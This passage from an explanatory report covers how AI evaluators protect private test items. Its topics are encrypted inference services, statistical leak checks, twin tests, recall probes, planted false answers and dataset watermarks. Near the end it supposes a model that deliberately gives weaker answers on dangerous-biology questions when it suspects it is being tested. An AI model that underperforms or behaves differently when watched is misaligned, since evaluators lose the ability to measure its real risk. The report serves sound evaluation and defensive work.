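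Cohere has added encrypted processing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation of its models. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company plans to publish all the software that serves the models, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. If Cohere does this and the builds are reproducible, an evaluator could check more of the software than AVERI could at Google.

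Google's Private AI Compute handles data from people's own devices. Before one machine trusts another, it checks the other's attestation against Google's "internal reference values". This can keep an intruder's machine out of the system, but Google decides which software counts as genuine, so the check doesn't protect an outsider against Google. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes the addition of a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. An evaluator would instead want a service that deletes each test item as soon as it has answered.

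These services could also protect items from court orders, which can force a company to hand over stored data whatever its contracts say. According to the forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI forced the company to produce 20 million user chats. A company that never had a readable copy of a prompt would have nothing useful to hand over. The post also warns that customers still have to trust the chip maker, the companies that carry the network traffic and the systems that monitor for abuse.

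Abuse monitoring matters most for tests of dangerous biology, because it is likely to flag the prompts. Those prompts stay private only if the monitor runs inside the enclave and sends none of their text to a reviewer.

In the 2026 pilots, the enclave ran code only after both sides had approved it. With an inference service, the developer writes the software and can update it at any time, so the evaluator's software has to check the attestation on every connection and stop the test if the hashes change. Unless the service hides that too, the developer can still see which account is sending requests and when, so it could in theory give a known evaluator a different model.

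Before an evaluator sends private items to one of these services, it should ask the developer:

- Can outsiders rebuild the software and get the same hashes, and has a professional auditor reviewed it?
- Does the evaluator's own software check the attestation, or does it rely on a program or service from the developer?
- What can leave the enclave apart from the encrypted answer, including safety alerts, error reports and web searches?
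- Does the attestation cover the weights, and do other customers get the same ones?

If the developer answers all four questions well, the service could protect the items as well as the 2026 pilots did, and perhaps better, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. If the developer can't answer the first two, the evaluator is still relying on a promise and should treat the service like an API with zero data retention. That means sending items from its semi-private set and holding back the reserve.

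## Checking whether items have leaked

An evaluator that has sent items to a developer can test the developer's later models for signs that they trained on those items, without seeing any training data. Every method misses some leaks, and several use up fresh items because the evaluator has to send items that the developer has never received.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | Does it expose new items? |
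|---|---|---|
| Compare scores on exposed and unseen items | Unseen items that are as hard as the exposed ones | Yes, the unseen items |
| Write a twin of the test | Time and people to write a matching set | Yes, the twin |
| Ask the model to complete an item | Items the developer has already received | No |
| Plant false answers | A developer that receives the answers | No |
| Look for a hidden marker | Markers in the items before the first run | No |
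| Compare the probabilities a model gives to text | Access to those probabilities, and matching unseen text | Yes, the unseen text |

### Comparing exposed and unseen items

Suppose a developer received 250 items last year, the evaluator held back another 50, and the developer's new model scores about 25%. If the model never trained on the 250 items, its scores on the two parts should differ only by luck. The standard error of the gap is

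√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 6.7 points

At the usual 95% confidence level, a gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 13 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 unseen items, so exposing more items would barely reduce it. For a 10-point gap to be significant, the evaluator would need about 100 unseen items.

Even then, the evaluator would miss many leaks. If exposure adds 10 points, the measured gap will fall below 10 by chance about half the time. To catch such a leak four times out of five, the evaluator would need more than 350 unseen items, which is more than it exposed.

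With only 50 unseen items, the check catches few leaks except large ones. If the model has learned a quarter of the exposed items and gets 60% of those right, its score on the exposed part rises by about 9 points, and the evaluator would notice the leak about one time in four. If it has learned half of the exposed items, the score rises by 17.5 points, and the evaluator would notice about three times in four.

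The calculation assumes that both parts are equally hard, which may not be true of FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 32 points higher on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI withheld than on those OpenAI had. That gap is about 2.4 standard errors, in the opposite direction from what exposure would be expected to cause. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of them were withheld. The withheld problems were probably easier for these models, by enough to hide a 10- or 20-point gain from exposure to the others.

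Faulty answers, like those Epoch AI corrected in FrontierMath, can distort the gap too if one part has more of them than the other.

Choosing the unseen items at random is the best protection against mistaking a difference in difficulty for a leak. If it is too late for that, the evaluator can check whether a model from another developer shows the same gap between seen and unseen items. Only OpenAI had the FrontierMath files, so if Claude also scores 30 points higher on the withheld Tier 4 problems, difficulty explains the gap.

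Test items are no longer unseen once the evaluator sends them through an API. An evaluator that draws a new random batch for each round of testing can still check for leaks by running the previous batch alongside the new one. With 120 items in each batch and a score of 25%, a gap of more than about 11 points between the two batches would be larger than chance would usually produce.

### ARC Prize's gap between public and semi-private scores

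ARC Prize watches a different gap, the one between scores on its public tasks and scores on the semi-private tasks it sends to developers' APIs. Developers can train on the public tasks, which may raise the public score. If the semi-private tasks leak, models can gain the same advantage on them and the gap shrinks, so a narrowing gap can be a sign that the tasks have leaked.

ARC Prize also uses the gap between public and semi-private results when it verifies open-source programs that outsiders submit. It accepts a new score only if the two results agree within a tolerance that depends on the benchmark.

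| Benchmark | Which tasks ARC Prize considers harder | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About the same | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public | 15 points |

The narrowing rule makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where public scores start out higher. It doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 as ARC Prize describes it. If the semi-private games are easier, their scores start out higher, and a leak would widen the gap. A gap can also narrow because models improve. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the semi-private games leaves almost no room for a difference.

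The right tolerance depends on the size of the test, so other evaluators shouldn't copy these figures. On two sets of 120 pass-or-fail tasks, a model that solves half of them on average will get scores more than 3 percentage points apart nearly two times out of three by chance alone.

### Writing a twin of the test

An evaluator that held back no test items can write a new set that matches the old one in style and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI introduced the best-known example, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wanted to find out whether models had memorised GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. The team had people write 2,108 new problems without help from any language model. Reviewers discarded a problem if a second person got a different answer. The team then matched the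 sizes of the answers to those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

The team tested in several ways whether the new problems matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Solvers given 15 minutes finished about four problems of either kind. Two models trained only on older data each did about equally well on both sets.

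The worst models scored 8% lower on the twin. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. The team thought strong models could probably solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. That is plausible, since the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8k and memorized answers could have raised their scores only slightly. The absence of a gap on an easy test is therefore poor evidence that nothing leaked.

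The method works for private tests, but few evaluators could afford it. To make a twin of the virologist's set, the same specialists would have to write the same number of new items, and items written a year later might be harder or easier. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends setting aside a random fraction of the items when building the test, which costs far less than writing a twin afterwards. A twin is also exposed after one use. The GSM1k team had to send its problems through APIs, and held back a few finished ones in case the others leaked.

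An easier option is to reword the exposed items. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, contaminated models lost their whole advantage when the wording changed. If a model's score drops sharply on reworded items, it has probably memorised the originals. The model may still have learned the answers even if its score doesn't drop, because a capable model can recognise a familiar laboratory fault described in new words.

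### Asking the model to complete an item

The evaluator can also give the model part of an item and ask for the rest. OpenAI did this in an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on bugs already fixed in public software, and reported it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). GPT-5 received each task and its human-written fix, then questioned three other models about the task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the three models revealed. Another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the details away itself, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

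GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited details of the description and the fix when given only a task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI published examples rather than a count of contaminated tasks, so readers can't work out how much of each model's score came from memory.

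A private item is harder for a model to recall than the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, because it may appear only once in the training data, while those fixes come from widely copied public code. But if a model recalls a private item, that is much stronger evidence of a leak, since the model could not have found the item on the public web. The evaluator should look for details that nobody could guess, such as an odd storage temperature in the virologist's question. The evaluator can also give the same request to a model released before the virologist wrote the item. If that model also gives the right detail, the detail was guessable.

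OpenAI's procedure would leak a private test, because GPT-5 received the answers. An evaluator should have the probing questions written by a person or by an open-weight model running on the evaluator's own machines. It should also use only items the developer has already received.

The audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Some were that hard because the scoring programs required details that the task never mentioned. In one case, the model's reasoning referred to a feature in a later version of the software. A private test can include a few such items to help detect leaks, since nobody should be able to get them right without inside information.

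### Planting false answers and markers

When a developer receives the answers as well as the questions, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, the evaluator can plant some wrong ones. Suppose 20 items have a false answer on file, and a clean model has a 1% chance of giving each one. A clean model would then give three or more of the false answers by luck in only about one test in a thousand. The evaluator has to leave these items out of the score, and the contract should say that the set contains false answers, or the developer may waste time on them. This method doesn't work if the developer receives only questions through an API.

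A more common marker is the canary string, a unique series of characters attached to every item. It lets developers filter the items out of their training data, and a model that repeats the string has probably trained on them. But as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out, anyone can remove the string, and a model may learn it from a web page that mentions the test. In a private test, the string also identifies each prompt as a test item to anyone reading the logs, which could help a developer collect the items as well as exclude them. The fake passwords in Dragos's campaign revealed people using stolen prompts rather than models training on them.

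Markers can sometimes be detected in a model after appearing only once in its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compared two kinds of marker under this condition. A random pattern called a Gaussian watermark gave a clearer signal than a canary based on one rare token, and ordinary text gave no signal.

A newer method hides the marker in the choice of words. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, choose 250 random pairs of fairly common words and keep the list secret. A language model then makes small edits to the items so that the two words in a pair appear together more often. To check a suspect model, the team asks it 20,000 times to write a question and answer. If the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs do, the model has probably trained on the marked items. The chance of a false alarm is known in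 advance, because a model that hasn't trained on them could favour the secret pairs only by chance.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, on 1,000 marked questions at a time. They detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs, while the best rival method that also needs only generated text detected it in 36. When marked items made up 3.3% of the training text, they detected the marker in all four models. At 0.7%, they detected it only in the two larger ones.

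This method suits private tests because the check sends the suspect model only a request to write a question, never a test item. The evaluator has to mark the items before their first run, and should make the edits with a model on its own machines, whereas Huang and colleagues used GPT-5. Someone must then review every item, since an AI judge found that the edits had changed the answer to about 4% of questions. In the virologist's question, for example, changing one word could alter the fault.

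The training conditions in the experiment also made detection easier. The team fine-tuned the models on the marked questions for three passes and did not test pretraining, the far larger first stage of training. A private set of 120 items, logged once among millions of conversations, would leave a much weaker signal. A developer could also remove the marker by thoroughly rewriting the items.

### Testing the probabilities a model gives to text

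A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to give higher probabilities to the tokens that appear in text it trained on. The difference is too small to show much about a single item, so statistical tests combine many items and usually compare them with similar text the model has not seen.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such tests on 25 models. The tests gave the right result in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%. The best test was right in 28 of 32 trials with a limited amount of text, but it needed a reference set that the model had not seen and that closely matched the suspect text. When the two sets differed in other ways, it raised false alarms. It also used at least 1,000 texts for the final comparison, more than many private tests contain.

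An evaluator with a randomly chosen reserve already has the matching unseen text that most auditors lack. But using it would mean sending the reserve to the developer, and many closed APIs would not return the probabilities these tests need. The tests would be more practical in an enclave, where the developer could let the evaluator's software read the probabilities and the reserve would stay hidden from the developer.

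*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes a check that examines how a model answers when its reasoning is cut off, and it can work without probabilities. With probabilities, 50 to 100 items are enough for a stable result, but an evaluator with neither probabilities nor correct answers needs about 1,000. The owner of a private test is in a better position because it has the correct answers and can use a version of the check based on them.

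Items that appeared only once or twice in a model's training data are very hard to detect by any of these methods. *Excess Separability* cites a method that examines a model's internal activity, which an API does not reveal. Given one item from the training data and one from outside it, that method would identify the training item 54% of the time if it had appeared once and 52% if it had appeared twice, compared with 50% for random guessing.

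### Why a clean result proves little

If a check finds nothing, either nothing leaked or the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate what a check could have found:

smallest detectable share of learned items ≈ 2.5 / (*e*√*m*)

Here *m* is the number of items and *e* is how far learned items stand out from the rest, in standard deviations. The formula is set for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real leak. It also assumes the evaluator knows accurately how a clean model would behave.

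With 300 items and an *e* of 0.5, a model would have to learn roughly 29% of the test before the check could be expected to detect the leak. If *e* is only 0.1, the check would miss the leak almost half the time, even if the model had learned every item. These figures are rough because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small tests. An evaluator can't measure *e* on a closed model without items it knows the model trained on, but it can calculate results for several plausible values of *e* and publish those results.

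Later training can also hide evidence of a leak. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that further training pushed the performance of ten detection methods towards chance, while much of the score inflation remained.

A model can also reach an answer without having seen the item. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five routes to an inflated score and argues that keeping a test private blocks only the direct one. A model may have trained on the published case report behind a question, on news of an event it is supposed to predict, or on thousands of questions of the same type. It may also find the answer during the test. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one FrontierMath problem with the help of a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about. Comparing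 exposed and unseen items won't reveal any of this if both are equally affected, so the evaluator should also read the record of what the model did.

The comparison is harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model gives weaker answers to questions about dangerous biology whenever it suspects it is being tested. If it recognises only the exposed items, it may do worse on them, which could cancel out any gain from memory and leave no gap between the two scores. If the style of the prompts reveals that both the exposed and unexposed items are tests, the model will do worse on both, and the scores will match but understate the danger. A model can also recognise a test that hasn't leaked, as when Gemini 3 Deep Think recognised ARC Prize's format from public tasks.

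In a test of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should investigate a large gap between scores on exposed and unseen items, whichever score is higher. If the evaluator can see the model's reasoning, it should look for remarks about being tested and count them separately for the two sets of items.

### What to do when a check fails

An evaluator that checks 20 clean models at the 95% level should expect about one false alarm. Before accusing anyone, it should compare the gap with that of another developer's model, look for faulty answers, and check whether a second method gives the same result. A hidden marker or a recall test is a good second method because neither uses up more of the reserve.

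If the evidence holds up, the evaluator should stop using the exposed items for that developer's models. If it can't tell which company on the route leaked them, it should retire them for every developer. It should then retest the model on reserve items with the same harness and settings, in an enclave if the developer can offer one. In the example with 50 unseen items, the score on those items alone has a standard error of about 6 points. A retest on 120 reserve items would reduce that to about 4.

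The evaluator should also ask the developer to search its training data for the exposed items, including reworded copies. The developer has already received the questions, so sending them again adds little exposure. For hazardous items, a few distinctive sentences may be enough for the search, and the evaluator should find out whether anyone outside the developer could have read the original items.

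The evaluator should then publish what it found, even if it can't prove how the leak happened. A short notice might read: "The model scored 42% on 250 items its developer had received and 24% on 50 it had not received. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance. The developer says it found no copies in its training data." The evaluator should also add a warning to any earlier scores that depend on the same items.

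Evaluators also need to publish results that show no leak, along with the smallest leak the check could have detected. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form to accompany each score, with "unknown" as a valid entry. For a closed model tested on the items through an API, "unknown" will often be the accurate entry.
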